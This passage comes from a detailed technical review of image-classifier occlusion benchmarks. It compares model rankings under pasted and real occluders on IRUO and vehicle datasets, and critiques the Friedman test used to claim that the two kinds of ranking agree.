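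At level 1, the pasted tests worked well for choosing a single classifier. Every test ranked a Swin model first, and the worst of these choices was 0.9 points less accurate under real occlusion than the best model. At level 2, the most accurate model under real occlusion was Swin with Mixup. White and black boxes also ranked it first, and the top model under zebra print was only 0.3 points behind it. The top models under noise boxes and cut-outs were versions of DeiT, which were 2.9 and 3.0 points behind, respectively. A model chosen at random would have been 8.8 points behind on average, so even the worst of the five tests was much better than guessing.

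However, the cut-outs nearly reversed the order of the top models. Among the six leading models at level 2, rho between cut-outs and real occlusion is −0.73, compared with 0.81 overall.

### The ViT anomaly

At level 1, 15 of the 70 pasted ranks are more than two places from the model's real rank, although Kassaw and colleagues write that models that change rank move by only one or two places. Their description does fit most of the models that change rank. Several of the 15 exceptions belong to ResNeXt with CutMix, which rises under every pasted occluder, and five belong to ViT, which drops from eighth place to last each time.

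ViT scores an unremarkable 80.0% on clear pictures and 65.9% under real occlusion at level 1, but only 36.3% to 42.9% under pasted occluders at the same level. White boxes lower its accuracy by 38.9 points compared with clear pictures, while no other model loses more than 4.9. ViT even scores lower with white boxes covering up to half of the object than any other model does when they cover more than half.

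This result is surprising for a transformer. DeiT is a close relative of ViT, and white boxes lower its score by less than 1 point. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and found that DeiT models withstood it better than ResNet-50 did. Kassaw and colleagues themselves show attention maps in which ViT picks out a mostly hidden tiger and largely ignores what is in front of it, which they take as a sign that such models can disregard occluders.

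The researchers do not discuss the drop. Their tables contain another oddity that may be related. ViT scores 80.0% on unoccluded objects in the full set, but only 67.4% in a smaller set they prepared for human volunteers. No other model falls by more than 4.7 points. A mistake in loading or running the model could produce numbers like these, and so could a real weakness in this trained copy. The researchers have put their code and models online, so rerunning ViT on the pasted pictures might reveal the cause.

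If ViT's scores with pasted boxes come from an error, the correlations without ViT are the better guide, and plain boxes reproduce the real ranking very well. If the scores are correct, users of pasted tests should worry, because a test with boxes would have rejected a model that is as good as ResNeXt in real scenes. Removing ViT raises the white-box correlation from 0.88 to 0.96 at level 1. It makes little difference at level 2, where ViT ranks only eleventh under real occlusion and so has fewer places to drop.

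### Whether only the occluder differs

The argument for substitution requires the real and pasted test sets to differ in little besides the occluder. Using the same videos for both helps. Qi and colleagues report that only 2% of the objects in OVIS stay unoccluded in every frame, so nearly every object that received a pasted occluder also appears behind a real one somewhere in its video. However, the real and pasted images still differ in more than the moment of the video they show.

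Real and pasted occlusion differ in how they affect the crop. OVIS draws its rectangles around only the visible part of an object. For example, a fully visible deer measuring 400 by 300 pixels gets a crop 400 pixels square, plus the margin. If a tree trunk hides the deer's right half, the rectangle shrinks to 200 by 300 and the crop to 300 pixels square, plus the margin. A classifier resizes every crop to the same dimensions, so the visible half of the deer looks a third larger than in the clear picture, and part of the trunk is cut away. Pasting a box over the right half instead leaves the crop at its original size, with the whole box in the picture.

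Crowding also makes the real and pasted tests differ. Qi and colleagues count 4.72 objects per frame in OVIS, compared with about 2 in an earlier video dataset. In a crowd, the animal in full view is often in front, so it is likely to be nearer the camera and larger. The animal behind it ends up in the real occlusion test, with part of another animal in the crop. If both are of the same class, the classifier may give the right label by recognising the one in front. If they are of different classes, such as a person in front of a horse, the classifier may answer "person" and be marked wrong. A pasted grey box causes neither problem. Kassaw and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with same-class occluders, and say that OVIS has no labels to separate them out.

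The mix of classes may also differ between the two tests. Boats and vehicles were dropped because they were almost never fully visible, and the remaining classes probably also vary in how often they are fully visible, though less. The published accuracy is the share of all pictures a model classifies correctly, so a class that is common behind real occluders but rare in the clear pictures will count for more in the real test.

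#### How much blur and size matter

The pictures for the human volunteers give a rough idea of how much these other differences matter. For that set, Kassaw and colleagues threw out blurred pictures and small targets, then drew eight pictures per class at each occlusion level, or 184 per level. Here is how much accuracy the models other than ViT lose on average, compared with unoccluded pictures from the same set:

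| Pictures | Loss at level 1 | Loss at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 14.1 points | 30.8 points |
| Filtered and balanced set | 9.1 points | 17.5 points |

Average accuracy on unoccluded pictures is about 82% in both sets, so the filtering and balancing made only the occluded pictures easier. With so few pictures, the difference at level 1 could be chance. The difference at level 2 is more than 13 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Much of the accuracy lost under real occlusion in the full test seems to come from blur, small targets or the class mix.

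The volunteers lost 8.5 and 14.7 points on the same filtered pictures, close to what the models lost. So some loss is unavoidable, even for people, when part of an object is hidden.

The filtered set's level 1 ranking uses real occlusion but only 184 pictures. Its rho with the ranking from the full real test is 0.86, or 0.89 without ViT. White boxes reach 0.88 and 0.96. On these figures, several thousand pictures with white boxes predicted the full real ranking at least as well as 184 carefully chosen pictures with real occlusion. The small set did not have the ViT problem, though, since it ranked ViT eleventh rather than last.

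#### Levels and repeated frames

Each occlusion level covers a wide range. A picture at level 1 may have 5% of the object hidden or 45%, and nobody knows how the real pictures are spread within that range. The spread of the pasted ones depends on the random placement of the boxes. If real occlusion at level 1 typically hides 40% of the object and pasted occlusion 15%, comparing results at that level doesn't compare equal amounts of occlusion. Swin's loss of less than 1 point under white boxes could mean that the boxes hid little of the object, or that they are easy to ignore.

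The boundary between the levels is also uncertain for real pictures. *COCO-OLAC* (2024), another dataset with real occlusion, uses the same bands and also relies on people judging by eye. Its annotators often found it hard to tell whether an object was more or less than half hidden, and put the doubtful pictures in the lower band. Annotators of other datasets may have put such pictures in the higher one. With pasted occluders, software always assigns the picture to the correct band.

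Finally, IRUO averages about 25 pictures per object, many of them near-copies, and all five pasted tests start from the same clear pictures. If those happen to include many frames of one cat that DeiT recognises and Swin doesn't, DeiT gains in all five rankings. Agreement among the pasted tests is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests would be, and ViT may well have come last in all five for a single reason.

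The correlations could be biased in either direction. Differences in framing, blur and class mix can make the rankings disagree for reasons unrelated to the occluder, in which case pasted occlusion is a better proxy than the figures suggest. Shared videos and near-identical frames can instead inflate the agreement and make pasted occlusion look like a better proxy than it is. The premise holds only loosely, and separating these effects would require new pictures.

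### Replications and newer models

A cleaner test would be to photograph an object alone, photograph it again behind an occluder without moving the camera, and paste a copy of the occluder onto the first picture. Part of the material for this exists in the Realistic Occlusion Dataset, which Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*. They put more than 40 objects from 16 classes on a wooden table, photographed each one in full view from a tripod, then took twelve more pictures as a painted block or piece of cardboard moved across the view. They did not paste copies of the occluders onto the clear photographs.

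A separate pasted set uses cut-outs such as drones, popcorn and skateboards to hide about 10%, 20% or 30% of each ImageNet picture. The eight models tested on both sets are four versions of Swin and four of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, in two sizes (tiny and small). Half of the eight were trained with Patch Mixing, an augmentation that inserts patches of one picture into another.

| Model | Pasted cut-outs | Photographed occluders |
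|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt tiny | 47.6% | 40.4% |
| ConvNeXt tiny + Patch Mixing | 48.9% | 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt small | 49.4% | 48.4% |
| ConvNeXt small + Patch Mixing | 50.1% | 48.4% |
| Swin tiny | 56.5% | 41.9% |
| Swin tiny + Patch Mixing | 57.2% | 40.2% |
| Swin small | 60.4% | 44.3% |
| Swin small + Patch Mixing | 60.2% | 48.2% |

The rank correlation (rho) between accuracy under pasted and real occluders, calculated from the published accuracies, is only 0.08. With pasted occluders, every Swin model beats every ConvNeXt model. With real ones, model size matters more than architecture, and the two ConvNeXt-Small models tie for first place. The pasted test would also have misled a developer deciding whether to use Patch Mixing with Swin. Patch Mixing slightly improved Swin-Tiny's accuracy under pasted occluders but reduced it under real ones, while the reverse happened for Swin-Small.

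This isn't a replication of the IRUO result, and 0.08 and 0.81 aren't directly comparable. The pasted column gives top-1 accuracy, while the photographed column gives top-5 accuracy. The objects and backgrounds also differ, and the photographs show only a few dozen objects, so a handful of them could change the ranking. The eight models have similar ImageNet accuracies, between 81.2% and 83.2%, and the IRUO results on close pairs suggest that the rankings of such models would agree poorly.

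Lee and colleagues also tested the eight models on computer-rendered scenes in which an object passes in front of the target. All four ConvNeXt models beat all four Swin models on these scenes, the opposite of the result with pasted cut-outs. The choice of synthetic occlusion can therefore reverse which kind of network appears to handle occlusion better.

Kassaw and colleagues published their paper in *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026, but the accuracies and ranks discussed here come from the 2024 preprint. Kassaw's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion*, uses the same benchmark and adds a method for helping transformers recognize objects behind sparse occluders such as fences. The dissertation is not an independent check because it has the same author and uses the same images.

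As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the comparison between real and pasted rankings on IRUO, or run a comparable test on models from 2025 or 2026, including vision-language models. The newest designs in the IRUO test, DeiT and Swin, date from 2021. Using pasted occluders to rank current models therefore assumes that a result from those older networks still holds.

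## Whether the published significance test answers the question

Kassaw and colleagues back up their line plot with a significance test, which gave p-values of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ at level 1 and 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ at level 2. They take this as evidence that any of the pasted occluders they tried will rank models appropriately. Although the rankings do agree, the test would also have given a significant result if real occlusion had put the fourteen models in exactly the opposite order, so these p-values are not evidence of that agreement.

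### How the Friedman test works

Milton Friedman published the test in 1937 for cases where several judges rank the same items, such as wine tasters ranking wines. Here the items are the fourteen models and the judges are the six types of occlusion, one real and five pasted. The null hypothesis is that every judge ranks at random. If that were true, high and low ranks would tend to cancel out, and every model's ranks would add up to about the same total. With k models and n judges, the statistic is

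$$Q = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

where R_j is the sum of the ranks that model j received. With 14 models and 6 judges, the expected sum is 45. At level 1, Swin with Mixup has ranks of 1, 2, 1.5, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8.5, or 36.5 below the expected sum. ViT's ranks add up to 78, or 33 above it. The squared differences for all fourteen models total 7,465.5, and the fraction in front of the sum is 1/105, so Q is 71.1. The published value is 71.0. The same calculation for level 2 gives 65.5, as published.

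When the judges rank at random, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 13 degrees of freedom and exceeds 22.4 only 5% of the time. Both values are far above 22.4.

In the appendix explaining the calculation, Kassaw and colleagues swap n and k, defining n as the number of models and k as the number of occlusion types. They also give k degrees of freedom instead of k − 1. These mistakes affect only the description, since the published Q and p-values match 14 models, 6 judges and 13 degrees of freedom.

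Six judges are few for the chi-squared approximation, but this isn't a problem here. *Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005) reports simulations in which the approximation rejected the null hypothesis too rarely when there were fewer than 20 judges.

### From Q to an average correlation

Q grows with the number of judges and models, so a large value doesn't by itself mean close agreement. Kendall's W removes this effect by dividing Q by its maximum:

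$$W = \frac{Q}{n(k-1)}$$

W is 1 when all the judges give the same order and 0 when every item gets the same rank sum. For IRUO it is 0.91 at level 1 and 0.84 at level 2. W also gives the average Spearman's rho over all pairs of judges:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{nW - 1}{n - 1}$$

This comes to 0.89 and 0.81. (These figures, like the other recalculations below, come from the published ranks and accuracies and are not results that the researchers report.)

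Q can be large even when judges barely agree. Legendre treated 35 species of mite as judges that ranked 70 soil samples by how abundant each species was. W was only 0.07, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.04, but the result was highly significant (p = 0.0001). Q works out at about 166, more than twice the IRUO value.

The IRUO averages are much higher, but they mostly measure agreement between rankings made with different pasted occluders. The six rankings form fifteen pairs, and only five of those pairs include the ranking from real occlusion.

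| Average Spearman's rho | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| The 10 pairs of pasted occluders | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| The 5 pairs of real and pasted | 0.83 | 0.83 |

At level 1, the overall average makes real and pasted occlusion look more alike than they are. At level 2, it slightly understates their agreement because zebra print has an average correlation of only 0.62 with the other four pasted occluders. Only the bottom row is relevant to whether pasted occlusion can replace real occlusion, so the overall average doesn't answer that question at either level.

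### Reversing the real ranking

We can check whether the test could have detected a failure by applying it to an invented one. Suppose real occlusion had ranked the models in reverse order, with CompositionalNet first and Swin with Mixup last, while the five pasted rankings stayed the same. Each real rank r would become 15 − r, and the rank sums at level 1 would change as follows.

| Model | Real rank | Rank sum | Reversed real rank | New rank sum |
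|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin + Mixup | 1 | 8.5 | 14 | 21.5 |
| Swin | 2 | 10.5 | 13 | 21.5 |
| Swin + CutMix | 3 | 18 | 12 | 27 |
| DeiT | 4.5 | 33 | 10.5 | 39 |
| DeiT + CutMix | 4.5 | 32.5 | 10.5 | 38.5 |
| DeiT + Mixup | 6 | 25.5 | 9 | 28.5 |
| ResNeXt | 7 | 48 | 8 | 49 |
| ViT | 8 | 78 | 7 | 77 |
| ResNeXt + Mixup | 9 | 52 | 6 | 49 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 56.5 | 5 | 51.5 |
| ResNeXt + Deep Feature | 11 | 67 | 4 | 60 |
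| ResNeXt + CutMix | 12 | 52.5 | 3 | 43.5 |
| VGG-16 | 13 | 70 | 2 | 59 |
| CompositionalNet | 14 | 78 | 1 | 65 |

The new sums are closer to 45, but the Swin models still have the lowest and ViT the highest. Q falls to 35.2 (p ≈ 0.0008). The same reversal at level 2 gives a Q of 29.5 (p ≈ 0.006). Both Q values are well above the threshold of 22.4, so the test would still have rejected randomness, and the published reasoning would have led to the same conclusion. But in this invented case, a buyer who relied on any of the pasted tests would have chosen one of the worst models for real scenes.

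Given the five pasted rankings, the test would have been significant for any ranking on real occlusion. Q is lowest when the real-occlusion ranking reverses the models' combined order on the five pasted tests, and even then it is 32.3 at level 1 and 27.9 at level 2.

Rejecting the null hypothesis means only that at least one judge agrees with one or some of the others, as Legendre explains. Five pasted tests that agree with each other are enough to make this true. In his example of four mite species at ten sites, three species had similar rankings, while the fourth had correlations with them of −0.42, 0.01 and −0.09. The overall test was still significant (p = 0.045).

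### Testing the real ranking on its own

Legendre also describes a test for a single judge. It repeatedly shuffles that judge's ranks while keeping the other judges' ranks fixed, and counts how often the shuffled ranks agree with the others at least as well as the original ranks did. For the fourth mite species the p-value was 0.71, so the test correctly gave no evidence that this species agreed with the rest. vegandevs' *Kendall coefficient of concordance* describes software that performs this test and also reports each judge's average correlation with the others.

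The real ranking in IRUO passes the test easily. Its average correlation with the pasted rankings is 0.83 at both levels, and fewer than one in a thousand random orders would correlate with them that well. If the real ranking were reversed, the average would be −0.83 and the ranking would fail.

This is better evidence than the published p-value because it depends on the real ranking. But the result is still easy to get, since any sensible test ranks the strongest of these models above the weakest. A buyer needs to know whether the pasted ranking is good enough to act on, not just whether it is better than random.

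### Fourteen entries, seven designs

Both tests also treat the fourteen models as independent, although ten are versions of Swin, DeiT or ResNeXt. Kassaw and colleagues even made one entry, ResNeXt with Deep Feature Augmentation, by training another entry, their best ResNeXt, for up to 20 more passes.

If a judge with no useful information happens to favour Swin, three models move up together instead of one, so large values of Q occur by chance more often than the chi-squared distribution predicts. As a rough estimate, if judges ordered the seven designs at random but always kept versions of the same network side by side, the 5% threshold would rise from 22.4 to the high twenties. The published p-values are therefore too small, although the published values of Q would still be far above the higher threshold.

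Keeping only the plain version of each design avoids the problem at the cost of a smaller sample. Spearman's rho between real and pasted occlusion at level 1 is then:

| Pasted occluder | All 14 models | 7 designs | 6 designs, without ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White boxes | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Black boxes | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Noise boxes | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Zebra-print boxes | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
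| Cut-out objects | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

With seven designs, all five correlations fall, because ViT's drop to last place has more effect when there are fewer models. Without ViT, white, black and noise boxes rank the remaining six designs in exactly the same order as real occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues similarly observed from their plot that the rankings varied less when they looked only at changes of architecture. The case for using plain boxes to compare architectures is therefore quite good, but it rests on six designs and on having a reason to exclude ViT.

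The Friedman test has the same flaw with seven entries. Reversing the real ranking lowers Q from 32.3 to 17.4, which is still above the 5% threshold of 12.6 for six degrees of freedom.

### A test that could fail

A better significance test would compare real occlusion with one pasted occluder at a time. Its null hypothesis would be that pasted occlusion is not a good enough substitute, and researchers would accept it only if they could reject that hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is instead that there is no difference, pasted occlusion could pass because the study was too small or noisy to detect one.

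"Good enough" needs a number, and researchers should choose it before they see any results. The conservation group, for instance, might accept a loss of up to 2 points of real accuracy from installing the pasted test's winner. The test would then go as follows:

1. Choose the pasted occluder, the occlusion level and the models, with one version of each network unless the purpose is to compare training methods.
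2. Take a bootstrap sample of whole videos, and use both the real and the pasted pictures from each.
3. Rank the models on both sets of pictures and record the loss from choosing the pasted winner.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and accept the pasted test only if the loss is below 2 points in at least 95% of the draws.

Noise inflates the measured loss, so the test is somewhat strict. This is safer than a test that is too lenient, which could lead to installing the wrong classifier.

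A synthetic test can also pick a good model by luck. At level 2, the model ranked first with zebra print was close to the best, even though zebra print had a low correlation with real occlusion. Anyone who needs more of the ranking than first place would need a second criterion. For example, they could require the pasted test to misorder fewer than 10% of the model pairs that are more than 2 points apart under real occlusion. The same draws of videos can show how certain that percentage is.

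The published accuracies suggest that some occluders would pass these criteria and others would fail, whereas the Friedman test gave a single result for all of them. At level 2, the winners under noise boxes and cut-outs fall outside the 2-point limit. At level 1, zebra print fails the 10% criterion with 11.6% of pairs reversed, while white boxes pass with 2.9%. These are single estimates without intervals, and a fair test would need new models or new videos because the limits should be set before the results are seen.

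It would probably need many more videos as well. The two classifiers in the earlier example are equally accurate but differ on 14% of pictures. For an 80% chance of showing that one is less than 2 points worse than the other, the standard error of the gap must be about 0.8 points, which takes roughly 2,200 independent pictures. IRUO has far more pictures than that, but if each of its roughly 180 test videos counted as a single observation, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the benchmark could only rule out losses of about 7 points or more. Rerunning the published models with a bootstrap over videos would show how much lower the true standard error is, and so whether the existing pictures are enough to test a 2-point limit.

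## An earlier vehicle benchmark with models built for occlusion

Four years before IRUO, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the same seven classifiers on vehicles behind pasted occluders and on vehicles behind real ones. They wanted to show that their new model copes well with occlusion, not to find out whether one test can replace the other, but their published accuracies make that comparison possible. Averaged over all levels of occlusion, the two rankings agree closely, with a rho of 0.89. For single levels and occluders, rho ranges from 0.46 to 0.86. (The correlations and picture counts in this section are calculations from the published accuracies.)

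The models are now mostly of historical interest. Gijzen and colleagues list them as earlier work and describe transformers as more robust to occlusion, largely because of their pretraining.

### Two sets of vehicles

The pasted set, Occluded-Vehicles, uses unoccluded photographs from PASCAL3D+, a pose-annotated dataset. It has six classes of vehicle, including cars, buses, bicycles and airplanes. Its four types of occluder (white boxes, noise boxes, textured boxes and cut-out objects) come from *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The occluder hides 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the vehicle, which are narrower ranges than IRUO's.

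For the real set, Occluded-COCO-Vehicles, the researchers cropped vehicles of the same classes out of COCO photographs and sorted them into the same levels, using the object masks that come with both collections. COCO's masks cover only the visible part of an object, so the hidden share is an estimate. The set has 2,036 clear pictures, 768 with light occlusion, 306 with middle-level occlusion and 73 with heavy occlusion. Because heavily occluded objects are scarce in COCO, *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020), a related paper on finding objects in larger scenes, used both the training and the validation pictures.

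All seven models learned from clear PASCAL3D+ vehicles. The real test therefore changes the source of the photographs as well as the occluder.

### How a CompositionalNet handles an occluder

A CompositionalNet uses an ordinary convolutional network to turn the picture into a grid of features, then replaces the network's final classification step with a comparison at each position. For every class it has four templates, roughly one per viewpoint, of the features to expect at each position, such as a wheel near the bottom of a car seen from the side. It also has five occluder models, learned from random photographs without any vehicles, which describe what clutter looks like anywhere in a picture. At each position p, the network calculates how well the template for class y explains the feature (E) and how well the best occluder model explains it (O), and keeps the larger value:

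$$s_y = \sum_p \max(E_{p,y},\, O_p)$$

The classifier picks the class with the highest total. If a dog stands in front of the wheel, the car template fits badly there, and the classifier uses the occluder model instead. O is the same for every class, so the hidden wheel lowers the car's total no more than the bus's.

Three of the seven models are CompositionalNets. CompNet-p4 takes its features from the fourth pooling layer of VGG-16, and CompNet-p5 from the fifth, where the features are more abstract. CompNet-Multi combines the two. Three others are VGG-16 itself; CoD, an earlier compositional model that matches features to a dictionary of parts; and VGG+CoD, which uses CoD's prediction only when VGG-16's confidence is low. *TDAPNet* (2019) introduced the seventh model, a network of the same name that uses attention to mask out occluded features in its lower layers.

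### Agreement by level

| Model | Pasted average | Real average | Pasted rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompNet-Multi | 95.4% | 89.9% | 1 | 1 |
| CompNet-p5 | 93.0% | 87.5% | 2 | 3 |
| TDAPNet | 92.8% | 86.4% | 3 | 4 |
| CompNet-p4 | 92.2% | 87.7% | 4 | 2 |
| VGG+CoD | 89.5% | 84.3% | 5 | 5 |
| CoD | 87.1% | 83.6% | 6 | 6 |
| VGG-16 | 83.6% | 81.0% | 7 | 7 |

These averages include the clear pictures, which make up a quarter of the real average but only a thirteenth of the pasted one. Leaving them out lowers rho slightly, from 0.89 to 0.86. Splitting the results by level has a much larger effect:

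| Pasted occluder | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| White boxes | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Noise boxes | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Textured boxes | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Cut-out objects | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Cut-outs agree best with real occlusion at the light and middle levels and worst at the heavy level. On IRUO they did worse than plain boxes at both levels, so the two benchmarks together give no general reason to prefer one type of occluder.

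Rho is low for boxes at the light level partly because the images are easy to classify. With white boxes, six of the seven models score between 96.7% and 98.6%, and three of them are within 0.2 points of each other. If CompNet-p4 had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have moved from sixth place to fourth and raised rho from 0.50 to 0.72. Even a misprint can change rho. The 2020 paper gives TDAPNet 98.6% with noise boxes at this level, but the *TDAPNet* paper gives 98.9%, which would lower rho from 0.48 to 0.36.

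Any of the pasted tests would have worked well for choosing a single model. CompNet-Multi ranks first under real occlusion at every level and first or joint first in every pasted test. But this was an easy case, because CompNet-Multi combines two of the other strong candidates. Without it, TDAPNet would have ranked first on cut-outs at the light level, although it is 3.3 points less accurate than CompNet-p4 under real occlusion.

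### CompNet-p5 at the heavy level

The correlation for cut-outs at the heavy level is low mostly because CompNet-p5 ranks sixth under cut-outs but second under both real occlusion and white boxes.

| Model | Real occlusion | Correct out of 73 | White boxes | Cut-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompNet-Multi | 79.5% | 58 | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| CompNet-p5 | 78.1% | 57 | 90.1% | 72.8% |
| CompNet-p4 | 76.7% | 56 | 86.3% | 88.1% |
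| CoD | 76.7% | 56 | 70.2% | 87.1% |
| TDAPNet | 74.0% | 54 | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| VGG+CoD | 69.9% | 51 | 71.6% | 87.2% |
| VGG-16 | 60.3% | 44 | 67.9% | 62.2% |

A developer choosing which layer to build on would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests with pasted occluders. CompNet-p5 scores 3.8 points higher than CompNet-p4 with white boxes but 15.3 points lower with cut-outs. Under real occlusion, CompNet-p5 classifies just one more image correctly than CompNet-p4.

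Kortylewski and colleagues suggest, following an argument in *TDAPNet*, that occluders with finely detailed shapes disturb the features in higher layers more. This would explain why cut-outs hurt CompNet-p5 and boxes don't. But real occluders also have irregular outlines, so they should hurt it too, and at the heavy level they don't appear to. At the middle level, CompNet-p4 is ahead by 1.3 points under real occlusion and 4.4 under cut-outs, which fits the explanation somewhat better.

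#### What 73 pictures can show

At 75% accuracy, 73 independent pictures give a standard error of 5.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 65% to 85%. The top five models differ by at most four correctly classified pictures. If CompNet-p5 had misclassified two more pictures, it would have dropped to fourth place. Rho would then have risen from 0.50 to 0.72 for cut-outs and fallen from 0.85 to 0.67 for white boxes, making cut-outs look like the better substitute.

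The small sample also affects the real average, which gives each occlusion level equal weight, so one heavily occluded picture counts as much as 28 clear ones. The average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, while CompNet-p4 and CompNet-p5 differ by 0.2 points.

The sample is still large enough to cast doubt on a very large gap. If CompNet-p4 and CompNet-p5 differ on a quarter of the pictures, the standard error of the gap between them is just under 6 points. If CompNet-p5 were 15 points worse than CompNet-p4 under real occlusion, as it is under cut-outs, a result that puts it one picture ahead would be about three standard errors away. Its poor result with cut-outs probably does not carry over to these real scenes.

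The change of photographs could also be responsible, but moving from unoccluded PASCAL3D+ pictures to unoccluded COCO pictures lowers the seven models' scores by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. The researchers also retrained some of the models on unoccluded COCO vehicles. CompNet-p4 and CompNet-p5 then tied at 82.2% at the heavy level, so training on the new source did not restore the large gap. The change of source might still matter more for hidden vehicles than for visible ones, and only pasting occluders onto the COCO vehicles would separate the two effects.

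### Adding ordinary networks

At least six of the seven models use VGG-16, and all but plain VGG-16 have some mechanism for dealing with occlusion. A high correlation among them is therefore weak evidence about how to choose between ordinary networks. An extended version of the paper, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020), helps because it reports results for ten models, including plain ResNet-50, plain ResNeXt, and CompositionalNets built on each.

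Rho between the overall averages falls to 0.54. Most of the drop comes from ResNeXt, which ranks last of the ten models under pasted occluders but ties for third under real ones. Without it, rho is 0.83. ResNeXt and VGG-16 average almost the same under pasted occluders, at 83.4% and 83.6%, but ResNeXt leads by 6.7 points under real occlusion. At the heavy level, VGG-16 leads by 6.3 points with cut-outs, while ResNeXt gets 11 more of the 73 real pictures right. ResNeXt also stays well ahead after retraining on clear COCO vehicles.

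The pasted test no longer reliably identifies the best model either. At the heavy level, the CompositionalNet built on VGG's fourth pooling layer ranks first with cut-outs, but it scores 76.7% under real occlusion, 11 points below the best model, a CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt. The ResNeXt model does rank first with white and textured boxes.

To explain the difference, Kortylewski and colleagues conjecture that ResNet and ResNeXt may have learned features during pretraining that change little when part of an object is hidden, and that this robustness may carry over to real occluders but less well to artificial ones. VGG's features lack this robustness, so a CompositionalNet built on VGG depends more on locating the occluder, and artificial occluders are easier to locate. No experiment in the paper isolates this cause.

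In both the vehicle benchmark and IRUO, ResNeXt is better than VGG-16 under real occlusion but worse with textured boxes at the heaviest level, by 8 points on vehicles and 13 on IRUO. The cut-out result from the vehicle benchmark doesn't recur on IRUO, where ResNeXt is 3 points ahead of VGG-16 with cut-outs at the heavier level.

### Why CompositionalNet came last on IRUO

CompositionalNets beat VGG-16 by a wide margin on occluded vehicles, whether the occluders were real or pasted. On IRUO, however, Kassaw and colleagues found that CompositionalNet ranked last of fourteen models under real occlusion and twelfth or thirteenth under every type of pasted occluder. Within each benchmark, the model's standing was similar under real and pasted occluders, so the type of occluder can't be the main reason its results differ between the benchmarks.

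The accuracies on clear pictures support this. On vehicles, the three CompositionalNets score between 97.4% and 99.3% without occlusion, compared with 99.2% for VGG-16. On IRUO, CompositionalNet is already far behind before anything covers the object:

| IRUO pictures | VGG-16 | CompositionalNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.5% | 66.7% | 8.8 |
| Real, up to half hidden | 60.9% | 50.8% | 10.1 |
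| Cut-outs, up to half hidden | 59.3% | 56.5% | 2.8 |
| Real, more than half hidden | 43.0% | 32.1% | 10.9 |
| Cut-outs, more than half hidden | 48.0% | 43.7% | 4.3 |

The type of occluder does have a smaller effect that isn't visible in the ranks. CompositionalNet's accuracy drops less from its level on clear pictures than VGG-16's does in nine of the ten pasted tests, but slightly more at both levels of real occlusion. A researcher who measured robustness by this drop would have concluded from the pasted tests that CompositionalNet's handling of occluders works on IRUO, and from the real test that it doesn't.

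Cropping may contribute to this. Kortylewski and colleagues explain that a CompositionalNet needs the object's centre to be near the centre of the crop, because its templates place parts at particular positions. IRUO crops are drawn around the visible part of the object, so only real occlusion shifts the object's centre away from the crop's centre. However, COCO's boxes are also drawn around the visible part, and CompositionalNets did well on COCO vehicles.

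#### Diversity of classes and scenes

Kassaw and colleagues attribute the conflict to IRUO's greater complexity, as it has a wider range of scenes and classes. They add that models designed for occlusion may depend on having few classes and known types of occluder. IRUO is harder. *TDAPNet* reports that people in the 2019 vehicle experiments recognised 98.3% of the vehicles at the heavy level of occlusion, but IRUO's volunteers averaged 80.0% on objects more than half hidden, even after filtering for blur and size.

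The number of classes alone is probably not the reason. Kortylewski and colleagues also compared a CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt with an ordinary ResNeXt trained with Cutout, using images from randomly chosen ImageNet classes with cut-outs pasted onto them.

| Classes | Clear: ResNeXt | Clear: CompositionalNet | Average: ResNeXt | Average: CompositionalNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
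| 50 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| 100 | 97.1% | 94.2% | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Here the average covers the clear pictures and all three levels of occlusion. The CompositionalNet loses some accuracy on clear pictures as classes are added, but it keeps its overall lead even with 100 classes. With 25 classes, about as many as IRUO has, it is only 1.4 points behind on clear pictures, rather than 8.8.

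The kinds of objects in the classes may matter more. Most of IRUO's classes are animals, and a template of part positions suits a bus better than a cat, which can curl up, stretch or turn its head. Kortylewski and colleagues say their model needs to handle articulated objects, such as animals, better. The part-based model of Zhu and colleagues also succeeded on vehicles, scoring 67.0% under heavy pasted occlusion compared with 62.6% for VGG-16. IRUO also includes classes that are hard to tell apart, such as bird, parrot and poultry, and the same templates would have to cover both the variety within each class and the small differences between classes.

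Blur and small targets don't seem to be the main problem. On the pictures filtered for the human volunteers, CompositionalNet still trails VGG-16 by 7.6 points when the object is in full view and comes last at both levels of occlusion.

#### Implementation and tuning

The CompositionalNet tested on IRUO may not have been set up well. Kassaw and colleagues built its part detectors and templates from clear IRUO pictures and tuned the weights of the two training terms that keep the detectors and templates matched to the data. But they tested only one CompositionalNet, and they do not say which layer it used or whether they tried more than four templates per class, which animals might need.

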